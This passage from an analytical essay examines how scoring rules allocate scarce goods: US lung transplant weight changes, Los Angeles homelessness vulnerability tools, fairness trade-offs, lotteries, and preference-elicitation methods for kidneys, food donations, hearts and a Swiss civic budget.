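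With little time, the SRTR simulated higher weights for placement efficiency and three new rating scales for distance. The most promising option raised the weight to 15 percent and cut the distance points more steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, to a quarter of the maximum. Under this option, lungs traveled about 100 nautical miles less, and the first 25 candidates on a typical list came from 14 hospitals instead of 16. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the simulation's margin of error, so the simulation could not rule out either no increase or a larger one. The rise was consistent with the original trade-off curve, where deaths increased once the weight went above 10 percent.

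Committee members doubted that fewer hospitals would make much difference. One explained that hospitals get an hour to answer the first notification and then 30 minutes for each candidate, even when several candidates are at the same hospital. Working through 20 candidates could therefore take 1 + (20 × 0.5) = 11 hours wherever they are, which suggests that the rules on response times matter more than distance.

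Others worried about patients who were already at a disadvantage. Short candidates, who are more often women, have the lowest transplant rates. An SRTR representative warned that being short and having type O blood multiply each other's effects, and that a higher weight could even increase skipping if hospitals tried to make up for the access these patients had lost.

All 12 members who voted chose to leave the score unchanged and monitor the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the 15 percent option and three abstained.

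Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to declare an emergency and raise the weight to 15 percent. In its summary (OPTN, 2025), the board acknowledged that skipping had already dropped sharply, and that for lungs it was close to its level before the score was introduced. The board also mentioned the need for improvement that would outlast the "observer-ship effects". This is probably the best argument for acting anyway, because OPOs might resume skipping once HRSA watched them less closely. The board also discussed what the decision would mean for restarting work on other organs.

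A later summary from OPTN (2026) describes the board's vote as a response to an HRSA directive. A body with wider responsibilities changed a number that specialists had been managing, as British ministers did when they took control of NICE's threshold.

To make room for the extra 5 points, the OPTN multiplied every other weight by 85/90:

| Part of the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 25 | 23.6 |
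| Post-transplant outcomes | 25 | 23.6 |
| Candidate biology | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

The four reduced weights stay in the same proportion to each other, but placement efficiency now counts 59 percent more relative to each of them. Irene's 38.5 points for everything except distance shrink to 36.4, and she gets 3 for distance, for a total of 39.4. James gets 28.8 points plus 13.5 for distance, for a total of 42.3, and receives the lungs. This example uses the old distance scale. The new scale is steeper, so Irene could fare worse if she is more than 400 miles away.

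The change took effect on 7 May 2026, five and a half months after the vote, a delay that is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The OPTN could have asked for public comments during those months, but it asked only after it had decided, and the comment period ran until 3 July. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups wrote to HRSA and the OPTN to ask whether there would be a comment period.

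### Who moves down the list

The most detailed estimate of the effects comes from a study in *CHEST*, as reported by the trade magazine RT. Maryam Valapour and colleagues analyzed 3,917 adult candidates at 61 hospitals. When they re-ranked candidates under the new rules, 23.9 percent of those who had been in the top ten for a lung fell out of the top ten. Candidates with type O blood lost the most priority.

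The researchers also estimated how many compatible donors each hospital's patients had access to, allowing for distance. Before the new rules, hospitals in the West had about 30 percent fewer than those in the Midwest. Under the new rules, the number fell in every region and the gap between the best- and worst-placed hospitals more than doubled, according to a letter from lung program directors in California and Washington.

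A fall in every region can't mean fewer transplants everywhere, because the number of donated lungs has not changed. Patients now have less chance of getting a distant lung, but they also face fewer distant competitors for a nearby one. The wider gap between hospitals is more worrying, since a patient in Seattle can't do much about where donors die. But both the gap and the 23.9 percent describe places in a queue. They don't show how many people will die, because some patients who drop out of the top ten will get another offer in time.

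Valapour attended the November committee meeting as SRTR staff, so the study's warnings were not entirely new to the OPTN. The program directors asked the OPTN to withdraw the change and complained that it had not openly reported the likely consequences beforehand.

Sinha at first emphasized the harm to fairness but changed position after reading other comments. In a second submission, Sinha argued that discussion can lead expert committees to bad decisions, so unanimous opposition does not prove that the board was wrong. Culyer's warning about group polarization supports this general point, but the committee gave specific reasons that the board could have answered.

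Sinha mainly argues that the old weights rewarded hospitals for letting patients become extremely ill. A growing share of recipients seem to be in the hospital when they get their transplant. If distance counts for more, some people could get lungs earlier, while they are still fairly well, and live longer in total even if deaths on the waiting list rise at first. This is plausible for patients near a donor. But the weight for urgency fell by less than 6 percent, so a hospital still gains almost as many points as before when its patient looks sicker.

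### Hospitals adapt to any score

Sinha's concern is an example of a wider problem. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that organ allocation is a game in which hospitals, OPOs and patients respond to the rules, but that designers treat it as a calculation with fixed inputs.

Their clearest example comes from heart allocation. In 2018, the OPTN began giving high priority to patients with a balloon pump in the aorta, and lower priority to those with a longer-lasting implanted pump. The share of recipients who had a balloon pump before their transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. Some of these patients may have needed one, but balloon pumps can cause bleeding and reduce blood flow to other organs. The rule was meant to detect urgency, but it may have led doctors to give some patients a riskier treatment.

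A continuous score like the one for lungs reduces this problem, because no single device moves a patient into a higher tier, but treatment can still change the ranking. Under the original weights, James is one point behind Irene. If hospital treatment raised his measured urgency from 40 to 45 percent of the scale, he would gain 1.25 points and overtake her.

Hospitals also respond to the way regulators grade them. The SRTR rates heart programs twice a year, partly on how many recipients still have a working transplant after one year. Data collection for one round closes in April, and Anagnostides and colleagues find a small but statistically significant jump in heart transplants in May. The jump is consistent with hospitals putting off risky operations until the next round, but it is too small to prove much. Hospitals can also protect their ratings by removing patients from the list before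 they die. About 20 percent of heart candidates leave the list for reasons other than a transplant or death, more than a third of them because the hospital considers them too sick.

Distance is harder to manipulate than urgency, which is one argument for the board's change. But patients can register at more than one hospital if they can afford the travel and extra evaluations. Only about 2 percent of heart candidates do so, and 80 percent of them get a transplant, compared with 73 percent of the others. Giving distance more weight probably makes a second registration near many donors more valuable.

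Anagnostides and colleagues suggest basing urgency on facts that hospitals can't easily change. They also suggest auditing a random sample of cases and penalizing hospitals for treatment they can't justify. For out-of-sequence offers, they would replace an OPO's discretion with fixed triggers, such as the time an organ has been outside the body.

They also give the best reply to their own argument, which is that a doctor who uses a device to raise a patient's priority may be correcting a score that understates how ill the patient is. Stricter rules would stop these corrections as well as the gaming. Random audits seem better than a ban because a doctor with a good reason can explain it.

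They report that skipping fell from 20 percent of allocations in 2024 to 9 percent by early 2026, after federal officials began to scrutinize it and before the new lung weights took effect. This supports their view that monitoring changes behavior. It will also be hard to attribute any further fall since May 2026 to the weights.

### After the comment period

Most of the published comments from patients and relatives opposed the change, many in the same words. The Lung Transplant Foundation said nearly 350 people had used its letter template before the deadline. Identical letters show that the decision upset the people it affects, but they don't add evidence about lungs.

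A comment from LifeLink of Florida, an organ procurement organization, is harder to dismiss as part of a letter-writing campaign. LifeLink accepted that the board has the final say, but asked the board to explain why it had departed from its expert committee and how it would watch for harm. Darren Lahrman, who signed the comment, was on the board when it voted. The director of a tissue-matching laboratory said in another comment published by the OPTN that nobody had modeled how the change would affect patients whose antibodies rule out most donors.

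Evidence on the results has been slow to appear. In November 2025, HRSA told the committee that about two months of data would show whether the change was working. The SRTR replied that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a significant change to show up quickly, and that patients might be much sicker by the time they reach transplant without dying. At a board meeting in June 2026, a member asked for out-of-sequence figures by organ to judge the lung decision. HRSA was still developing them, according to OPTN (2026).

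By early November 2026, the OPTN had not announced whether it would keep the new weights. HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) announced a board meeting for late September, but the OPTN news items that HRSA lists up to 6 November include only other decisions. One item, dated 6 November, is the appointment of Abbas Ardehali, a lung transplant surgeon in Los Angeles, to a vacant regional seat on the board. Ardehali had signed the program directors' letter against the change. HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026) describes a planned regulation that would let the federal government enforce certain OPTN policies directly for the first time. If the regulation covers the order of offers, it could address skipping without changing anyone's score.

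Under the board's resolution, the emergency weights expire in May 2027, 12 months after they took effect, unless the board adopts or replaces them first.

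## Prioritizing homeless people for housing by score

Outside medicine, US homelessness services also use scores to decide who gets permanent supportive housing, a scarce public good that combines an affordable home with help from a caseworker. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues report in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) that more than 75,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles in January 2024, while the housing system there had 22,266 permanent units, most of them already occupied.

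Housing projects used to fill vacancies first come, first served, or from their existing clients, according to the Hilton Foundation (2015). Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required communities that take its money to assess everyone in the same way and put the most vulnerable people first. Officials call this coordinated entry. *Coordinated Entry Systems Brief* (2026) lists the usual signs of vulnerability as a long time without a home, disability, and poor physical or mental health.

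### The VI-SPDAT

Many communities measured vulnerability with the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a questionnaire from the consulting firm OrgCode. By 2015, more than a quarter of the roughly 400 regional bodies that coordinate homelessness services were using it. The questionnaire has 35 questions about housing history, risks, daily functioning and health, and the answers add up to a score from 0 to 17. In Los Angeles, a score of 8 or more put someone in line for supportive housing, and people with the highest scores went first.

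NICE uses the EQ-5D questionnaire to calculate averages across a population, but the VI-SPDAT ranked individuals. Tens of thousands of people were scored on an 18-step scale, so one answer could move someone past thousands of others.

The version in *Street-Level AI* (2025) includes questions that are hard to answer truthfully, such as whether people sell their prescribed painkillers or have legal problems that could put them in jail. Admitting to these raises the score, but a client may not know that. One told researchers in Los Angeles, "I don't think I was aware that it was an assessment." A case manager described going over the questions with clients a week or two early when the agency wanted to raise their "housing score". So the same person could score differently depending on who asked and when, although these interviews can't show how large the differences were.

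OrgCode has repeatedly said that it did not design the VI-SPDAT questionnaire for matching people to housing, and it no longer supports the tool, according to *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025). Some places have kept it. Santa Clara County in California still lists VI-SPDAT forms updated in June 2025 (Bitfocus' *Forms & Manuals*).

### Testing the score against what happened next

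The most detailed test comes from a three-year project by researchers at two Los Angeles universities, working with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA). CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) explains how the team linked 71,747 VI-SPDAT assessments from 2015 to 2018 to two years of later county records. It counted a person as vulnerable if the records showed at least one of these adverse events:

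- an emergency or inpatient visit at a county health facility
- a mental health crisis that needed stabilization
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
- a death recorded by the medical examiner

In pairs of people where only one went on to have an adverse event, the VI-SPDAT ranked that person higher 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

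The errors also differed by race. The team converted scores into predicted risks. Among people who later had an adverse event, the average predicted risk was about 46 percent for White people and about 40 percent for Black people. The gap between White and Latino people was about 3 points.

It is less clear that the lower scores kept Black clients from getting housing. Staff also used information from caseworkers when matching people to homes, and a LAHSA committee found that Black clients received supportive housing at least as often as other groups. But they returned to homelessness much more often.

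### A new tool for Los Angeles

The researchers set up an advisory board of about 20 people, roughly three-quarters of whom had been homeless. A second group of about 15 came from LAHSA, the county's mental health department, funders and similar organizations. The team presented both groups with several possible definitions of vulnerability and the strengths and weaknesses of each. The list of adverse events came from those discussions.

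A machine learning program then gave each answer points based on how well it predicted an adverse event. Some high scorers in the training data had received housing, which may have kept them out of the hospital or jail. A model that ignored this could underestimate the risk to similar people and rank them too low, so the team tried to remove the effect of housing from the data.

In this table, accuracy means how often a tool ranks someone who had an adverse event above someone who did not:

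| Tool | Accuracy | Largest racial gap in missed risk |
|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT, 35 questions | 54% | 8.5 points |
| Questionnaire fitted for accuracy alone | 64% | Not given |
| Final tool, 19 questions | 60% | Under 1 point |
| Model using about 100 facts, mostly from county records | 83% | Not given |

Nearly eliminating the racial gaps made the final tool 4 points less accurate. The researchers said they could not judge how much accuracy to give up for equality, so they showed the advisers interim results and revised the tool after hearing their views. The program had needed only nine questions, but the advisers thought this was too few and restored others they considered important, which barely changed accuracy or the gaps. They also rewrote questions, voted on the wording and acted out interviews until they and the researchers agreed. The work on wording was deliberation in Culyer's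 sense, but LAHSA kept the decision on how to use the score.

The advisers could choose only among things county databases record. A death and a night in jail each count as one adverse event, and a woman who is assaulted but never goes to a county hospital counts as safe. Jail bookings also depend on where the police patrol. In the 2023 scoring, someone the police had held for more than 24 hours in the past six months got 5 points, while someone who had stayed overnight in a hospital got 1.

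Case managers tried the new tool with 49 clients, and 90 percent of them thought it gave a good picture of their experience of homelessness. Of the 30 who remembered taking the VI-SPDAT, 55 percent preferred the new version. But the 60 percent accuracy figure comes from applying the new point values to old answers to the original questions. The pilot couldn't show whether the reworded questions predict as well, because the team did not keep the answers.

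CESTTRR recommended against a minimum score for housing, since groups can differ in their average score even on an unbiased tool. Los Angeles was already using a minimum score. According to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024), anyone with a VI-SPDAT score of at least 8 could get priority, depending on other factors. This made the difference between 12 and 13 matter less, but someone could still be excluded for scoring 7 instead of 8.

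The 19-question tool is now called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, and by April 2026 the county was training staff to use it in place of the VI-SPDAT for adults (LA County HSH, *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, 2026). Two months later, HUD announced it was suspending all funding to LAHSA. LAHSA counted 6,221 households in supportive housing that depended on the money (*Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System*, 2026). A judge kept the suspension on hold (Schrank, *Judge keeps Trump suspension of LAHSA on hold*, 2026). Under a November settlement, the county will take over grants and administrative duties by 2027 (Hall, *LAHSA Settles Federal Suspension Lawsuit with HUD*, 2026).

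### Questionnaires or government records

Officials in Pittsburgh and rural Missouri have also looked to algorithms that predict risk, according to Vox's *Homeless people in the US aren't getting the services they need* (2024). Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, scores people mainly from government records instead of their own answers, so clients don't have to describe their worst experiences to a stranger, and coaching doesn't raise their scores. The 83 percent in the Los Angeles table suggests that records can also predict much better than a short questionnaire.

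The weakness is that some people leave few records. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, show that when places are very scarce, a group with better data can get nearly all of them. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 300 who will come to harm. In the first group, good records pick out 100 people with a 90 percent risk. In the second, records are so thin that everyone appears to have a 30 percent risk. A county has 100 homes:

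| Rule | Homes for first group | Homes for second group | People reached who would have come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk first | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Same number of homes for each group | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Same chance for everyone who would come to harm | 25 | 75 | 45 |

The last rule, known as equal opportunity, is a common standard in research on algorithmic fairness. Here it sends three-quarters of the homes to the group the county knows least about and halves the number of people reached. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this loss can be far larger, and propose a looser version that compares groups only by the people the county could have found. In this example, that version gives each group 50 homes. Changing the rule can't reduce the underlying conflict, but better records for the second group would.

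### Greatest risk or greatest benefit

The Los Angeles tool ranks people by risk, the equivalent of need in the UK's debate over livers. The county could instead house the people for whom a home would make the most difference. Suppose it has one vacant apartment and three invented applicants. The table gives each person's chance of an adverse event over the next two years, and of having a stable home at the end of them:

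| Applicant | Adverse event: without → with the apartment | Reduction | Stable home: without → with the apartment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | 80% → 70% | 10 points | 5% → 50% | 45 points |
| Lucia | 55% → 20% | 35 points | 45% → 85% | 40 points |
| Marcus | 30% → 15% | 15 points | 10% → 90% | 80 points |

Karim has the highest risk, but a severe illness will keep putting him in the hospital wherever he lives. The apartment would protect Lucia the most. Marcus is fairly healthy and his main problem is that he can't afford rent, so the apartment would raise his chance of leaving homelessness for good more than it would for the other two.

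An analyst could estimate the QALYs that each of them would gain, but a QALY measures health and leaves out privacy, safety from violence, and whether a parent can live with their children. There is no agreed exchange rate between a prevented jail booking and a stable home. If preventing an adverse event counts twice as much as providing a stable home, Lucia (35 × 2 + 40) and Marcus (15 × 2 + 80) tie at 110 points. Lucia ranks first if the weight is any higher, and Marcus does if it is any lower. Karim, whom the risk rule puts first, does not rank first at any weight. A shared unit would not settle his claim either, since NICE already used QALYs and still added extra weight for severe illness.

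Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk. Researchers can check a risk prediction for people who stay homeless by waiting two years and looking at the records. But nobody can observe Lucia both with and without the apartment, so researchers have to compare people who got housing with similar people who did not. If caseworkers chose clients who seemed likely to cope, the housing will look more effective than it was.

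Johnston and colleagues showed 13 Los Angeles policymakers a system that tries to make this comparison. The system, designed by Tang and colleagues, uses past records to assign each client to a queue for supportive housing, short-term rent assistance or services alone, so that as many people as possible leave homelessness. The policymakers were open to such a tool if it worked alongside human decision-makers, but disagreed about its design. The researchers recruited them through a contact at LAHSA, so the interviews are weak evidence of what most applicants would think.

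The system can also equalize the rates at which racial groups receive supportive housing or the rates at which they leave homelessness, but an allocation rarely achieves both, so users have to choose. If Black clients return to homelessness more often after the same help, housing them at the same rate as other clients leaves them worse off, and equal outcomes may require housing them at a higher rate.

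### When supply shrinks

Even a perfectly accurate ranking can create gaps between groups. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) model two ways to divide a fixed number of places. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets a place before anyone in the next. Under weighted shares, each category gets a set percentage of the places. Both rules give people in the same category equal chances, so any gap between groups comes from the rule itself.

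Suppose a city puts families first. It has 200 people in families and 800 single adults, and 100 people in each category are refugees. These are the results of strict ranking:

| Places | Refugees housed | Others housed | Difference | Refugees' chance relative to others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75% | 56% | 19 points | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5 points | 4 times |
| 100 | 25% | 6% | 19 points | 4 times |

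The refugees' advantage in percentage points is the same with 600 places as with 100, but their relative advantage is three times as large with 100. Moon and Guha argue that officials may be satisfied with the percentage-point difference, while a homeless person compares chances and feels the relative one. This is plausible, but they did not test it by asking homeless people.

With 100 places, reserving 70 percent for families and 30 percent for single adults would cut the refugees' advantage from 4 times to about 2.5 times. It would also house 30 fewer people in families.

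Moon and Guha ran the same comparison on Toronto shelter data from October 2024, with enough housing for 5 percent of the people in shelters. Under strict priority for families, 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of others would get a home, so refugees would have a 26 percent better chance. Weighted shares of 70 and 30 percent, which they chose arbitrarily, cut this advantage to 13 percent. The relative gap in Toronto was modest. In their equations it can grow without limit, but only when one group is almost absent from the top category.

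These gaps can be fair. If homelessness does more harm to children than to adults, a city may have good reason to put families first and accept the effect on other groups. The model would at least let officials see that effect before they adopt the rule.

### Better predictions, more places or better help

An agency with extra money can improve its ranking, serve more people or give each person more help. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for comparing these options. The planner first defines success. The software then simulates the best available targeting for each combination of data, number of places and size of benefit, so the planner can compare what an extra dollar achieves in each use.

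They tried it on a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households and a hypothetical program of $100 cash payments. Surveying a household to estimate its poverty costs about $13. The program starts with data on 20 percent of households and pays 5 percent of them.

If success means reaching as many poor households as possible, paying one more household does more good than surveying one more, but costs about eight times as much. These effects cancel out, so the program already has the right balance. The researchers then used a standard formula from development economics that gives more credit for helping the very poorest. It counts $100 for a household living on $500 a year about seven times as much as $100 for one living on $1,000. With the same costs and survey, they now found that the program should collect more data and pay fewer households.

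With data coverage fixed at 20 percent, the best payment size also depended on the budget. Large payments to a few households did the most good when the budget was small, and smaller payments to many households did the most good when it was larger.

Their other test used a 2 percent sample of German employment records to find job seekers at risk of being out of work for a year or more. Most of the gain from prediction came from records of people's past dealings with the employment agency. Once the agency had those records, it did better by helping more people than by collecting more data, though the researchers had to assume what the data would cost.

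None of this concerns housing, where a place costs far more than $100, but the Los Angeles results allow a rough comparison. Among the tenth of people whom the VI-SPDAT ranked highest, 49 percent later had an adverse event, compared with 57 percent for the new tool. If the county gave 1,000 homes to people in the top tenth, it would reach about 490 people at risk with the old tool and 570 with the new one. Reaching 570 with the old tool would take about 1,160 homes. By this measure, the new questionnaire is worth 160 extra homes and costs much less. But the measure leaves out the benefit of housing people who would have avoided an adverse event, as Marcus would in most cases, and building 160 homes would get 160 more people off the street.

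### Lotteries and queues

When a score predicts harm only slightly better than a coin toss, a lottery has clear advantages. Every eligible person has the same chance, nobody has to recount an assault or an addiction to earn points, and coaching can't improve anyone's odds. A lottery would also produce the evidence that the benefit rule lacks. Because winners and losers would differ only by luck, comparing them later would show what housing achieved. Researchers already study US charter schools this way, because many admit students by lottery.

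Queues give weight to time spent waiting, and they are easy to explain. In the system that Tang and colleagues designed, clients or their case managers could find out their place in line and estimated wait. The existing process in Los Angeles withholds some information from clients, partly to stop them from gaming it, which is hard to reconcile with Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition. But a queue favors people who hear about it early and whom staff can still find when their turn comes, and some of the sickest will die before they reach the front.

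Moon and Guha accept that lotteries and queues are arguably fairer as procedures. But they add that when some people need housing much more than others, ignoring need may be ethically or politically impossible. A simple lottery treats Karim, who has an 80 percent chance of an adverse event, the same as Marcus, who has a 30 percent chance.

The strength of this objection depends on how well anyone can tell Karim from Marcus. Replacing the VI-SPDAT with a lottery would have lost very little accuracy, but replacing a model as good as the one built on county records would lose a lot. CESTTRR suggests that even the VI-SPDAT may have been better than no tool, because staff who rely on their own judgment can be biased too. That is a reason to prefer a weak score to unguided discretion, but not to a lottery, which gives staff no say in who wins.

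A county could also combine the two by drawing lots with more tickets for people at higher risk. If tickets were proportional to the risks in the table, Karim would have nearly a one-in-two chance of the apartment, Lucia one in three and Marcus a little under one in five. Or the county could house the few most urgent cases first and draw lots among people whose scores are too close for the tool to separate reliably. It would then have to decide what counts as urgent, and applicants just below the cutoff would need a way to challenge their scores.

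## Algorithms that learn allocation values from people's choices

Someone has to decide how much each consideration counts in a score that ranks people for housing or donor organs. Some researchers try to learn these weights from recorded choices, a method called preference elicitation. People choose repeatedly between hypothetical patients, charities or policies, and a program finds the weights that best reproduce their choices. This lets more people than the designers shape the values, but most participants choose quickly and never have to give a reason.

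### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but has the wrong blood type. In a kidney exchange, two such patients can swap donors, as can three or four in a loop. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked people recruited online how to break the ties.

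First, 100 people listed characteristics that morally ought to count in a kidney policy and ones that ought not to. Age got 80 mentions as something that should count, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health behavior, such as diet and drug use, got 53, and general health got 44. Having dependents got only 18, so the researchers left it out.

Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each type of patient a score *p* such that:

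chance that someone chooses A over B = *p*(A) ÷ (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

| Patient | Fitted score | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
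| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

According to the model, 81 percent of people (1 ÷ 1.236) would choose the first patient over the second. This means that most people agree on which of the two to pick, not that they think the first patient's life is worth four times as much.

The program uses the scores only after it has found the largest possible number of transplants, because nobody in the survey compared one young patient with two old ones. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient had about the same chance of a match until the scores were used, when the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

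The researchers also tried the nearly equal scores in the last column, and the results hardly changed. A tie-break uses little more than the order of the scores, so a preference that 51 percent of people share can settle a tie as firmly as one that 99 percent share.

The scores also don't show why participants ranked a heavy drinker below someone who had had cancer. They may have expected the drinker to damage the new kidney, or may have blamed the drinker for needing one. Federal officials could ask Oregon why it ranked alcoholic cirrhosis so low, but a fitted score doesn't include reasons that anyone could examine. Freedman and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and did not recommend using its weights in a real exchange.

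### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from stores and sends volunteers to deliver it to food pantries, shelters and similar organizations. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 percent of the organizations got 70 percent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 23 staff members, volunteers, donors and recipient organizations to build an algorithm that recommends recipients.

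Each participant judged 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, how recently they had received food and five other factors. A program fitted weights to each person's answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and then chose between those rules and the fitted model. Ten preferred the model.

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organizations, and the models vote by the Borda rule. With *m* organizations, first place earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and last place 0. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others, and on average they gave the staff 46 percent. Here is an invented vote in which everyone within a group agrees:

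| Pantry | Staff (46 votes) | Recipients (24) | Volunteers (19) | Donors (11) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 138 |
| Eastgate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| Southgate | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 140 |
| Westfield | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 122 |

Eastgate comes first overall, although no group ranked it first. The software shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring organizations and how each group ranked them. The dispatcher then makes the final choice.

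Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better than the dispatchers on every measure. But their distribution was not a hard standard to beat, because they had not planned it and it partly reflected whom they remembered giving food to recently. Choosing recipients at random would have reduced the inequality figure further, to 32, but would not have favored poorer areas.

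The way the researchers asked questions affected the values they recorded. When one staff member compared pairs of options, she pictured real deliveries and gave priority to travel time, but her written rules favored poor areas. She eventually chose the model fitted to her comparisons. The director of a shelter and food pantry rejected his fitted model, even though it predicted 90 percent of his later choices and his own rules predicted only 76 percent. He thought a policy should come from principles, not from case-by-case decisions.

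### Choosing between outcomes for heart transplants

Some of the critics of the pairwise exercises in US organ policy have now tried their alternative, which is to ask people about results instead of patients' attributes. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, showed people two sets of results for the whole US heart transplant system and asked which they preferred. Participants could also answer "too close to call". This table shows one such pair, along with the weights that the researchers derived from all the answers:

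| Outcome | Option A | Option B | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate in economically distressed areas | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
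| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The algorithm assumes that each person has a fixed weight for every outcome and prefers the option with the higher weighted total. Each answer rules out some possible weights. Suppose there are only two outcomes, life-years with weight *w* and survival with weight 1 − *w*. One option is better by 0.2 on life-years, and the other is better by 0.3 on survival. Someone who picks the first must have 0.2*w* > 0.3(1 − *w*), so *w* is above 0.6. The next question can test whether it is above or below 0.8.

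With six outcomes, the algorithm works in two phases:

- It asks up to 30 questions, each of which cuts through the center of the weights that are still possible.
- If too many possibilities remain, it takes a grid of millions of candidate weightings and has the person rank a small random sample of them, two at a time. It discards every candidate that the answers rule out and repeats this until it can pick a winner.

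Assuming that people have fixed weights and always answer consistently, the researchers prove that the result lies within a chosen distance ε of the person's true weights and that, for *d* outcomes, the expected number of questions grows no faster than *d*² log²(1/ε) log(*d* log(1/ε)). They also prove that if the only restriction on people's preferences is that more of a good outcome is never worse, finding the best option could take a number of questions that grows exponentially with *d*.

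Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, 14 of them with doctorates. They needed 40 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Another 22 people gave up after an average of about eight questions, and the researchers excluded them. Everyone who finished then answered ten more questions as a test. The fitted weights correctly predicted 80 percent of the answers that expressed a preference, or 94 percent when the researchers also counted near misses as correct. Fixed weights therefore describe these people fairly well, but not as exactly as the proof assumes.

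The researchers averaged the weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts accordingly. The network learned by imitating the allocations that would have been best in hindsight for January to March 2019. They then simulated the rest of that year:

| Outcome | Current rules | Largest predicted gain first | Learned policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
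| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average distance | 610 miles | 745 miles | 731 miles | 322 miles |
| Weighted total, relative to perfect foresight | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

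Little of the increase from 66 to 95 percent comes from the survey. Without the survey, a policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years reaches 92 percent. Using the survey adds 3 points, mainly through better access for disadvantaged patients. The gain in life-years is also probably overstated, because the simulation measures it with the same kind of predictions that the new policies use to choose patients. The current rules' score of 66 percent is based on the values of 26 people, most of them highly educated.

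### A budget rule that includes discussion

Preference elicitation usually replaces discussion, but a foundation in Winterthur, Switzerland, uses both. Each year it invites about 40 residents, chosen by lot, to distribute roughly 400,000 francs to cultural projects. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which 38 residents considered 121 proposals and funded 43.

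The residents first agreed on eight aims for the money and voted online on how much each aim should count. They then met in small groups, one for each aim, to discuss how well the proposals served that aim. Finally, each resident, working alone, distributed points among the proposals.

The formula that combines these judgments extends the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget as virtual money. A project can win only if its supporters can pay for it together. At a price *q* per point, each supporter pays *q* times the points they gave the project, or all their remaining money if that is less. The method funds the project whose cost can be covered at the lowest *q*, deducts the payments and repeats.

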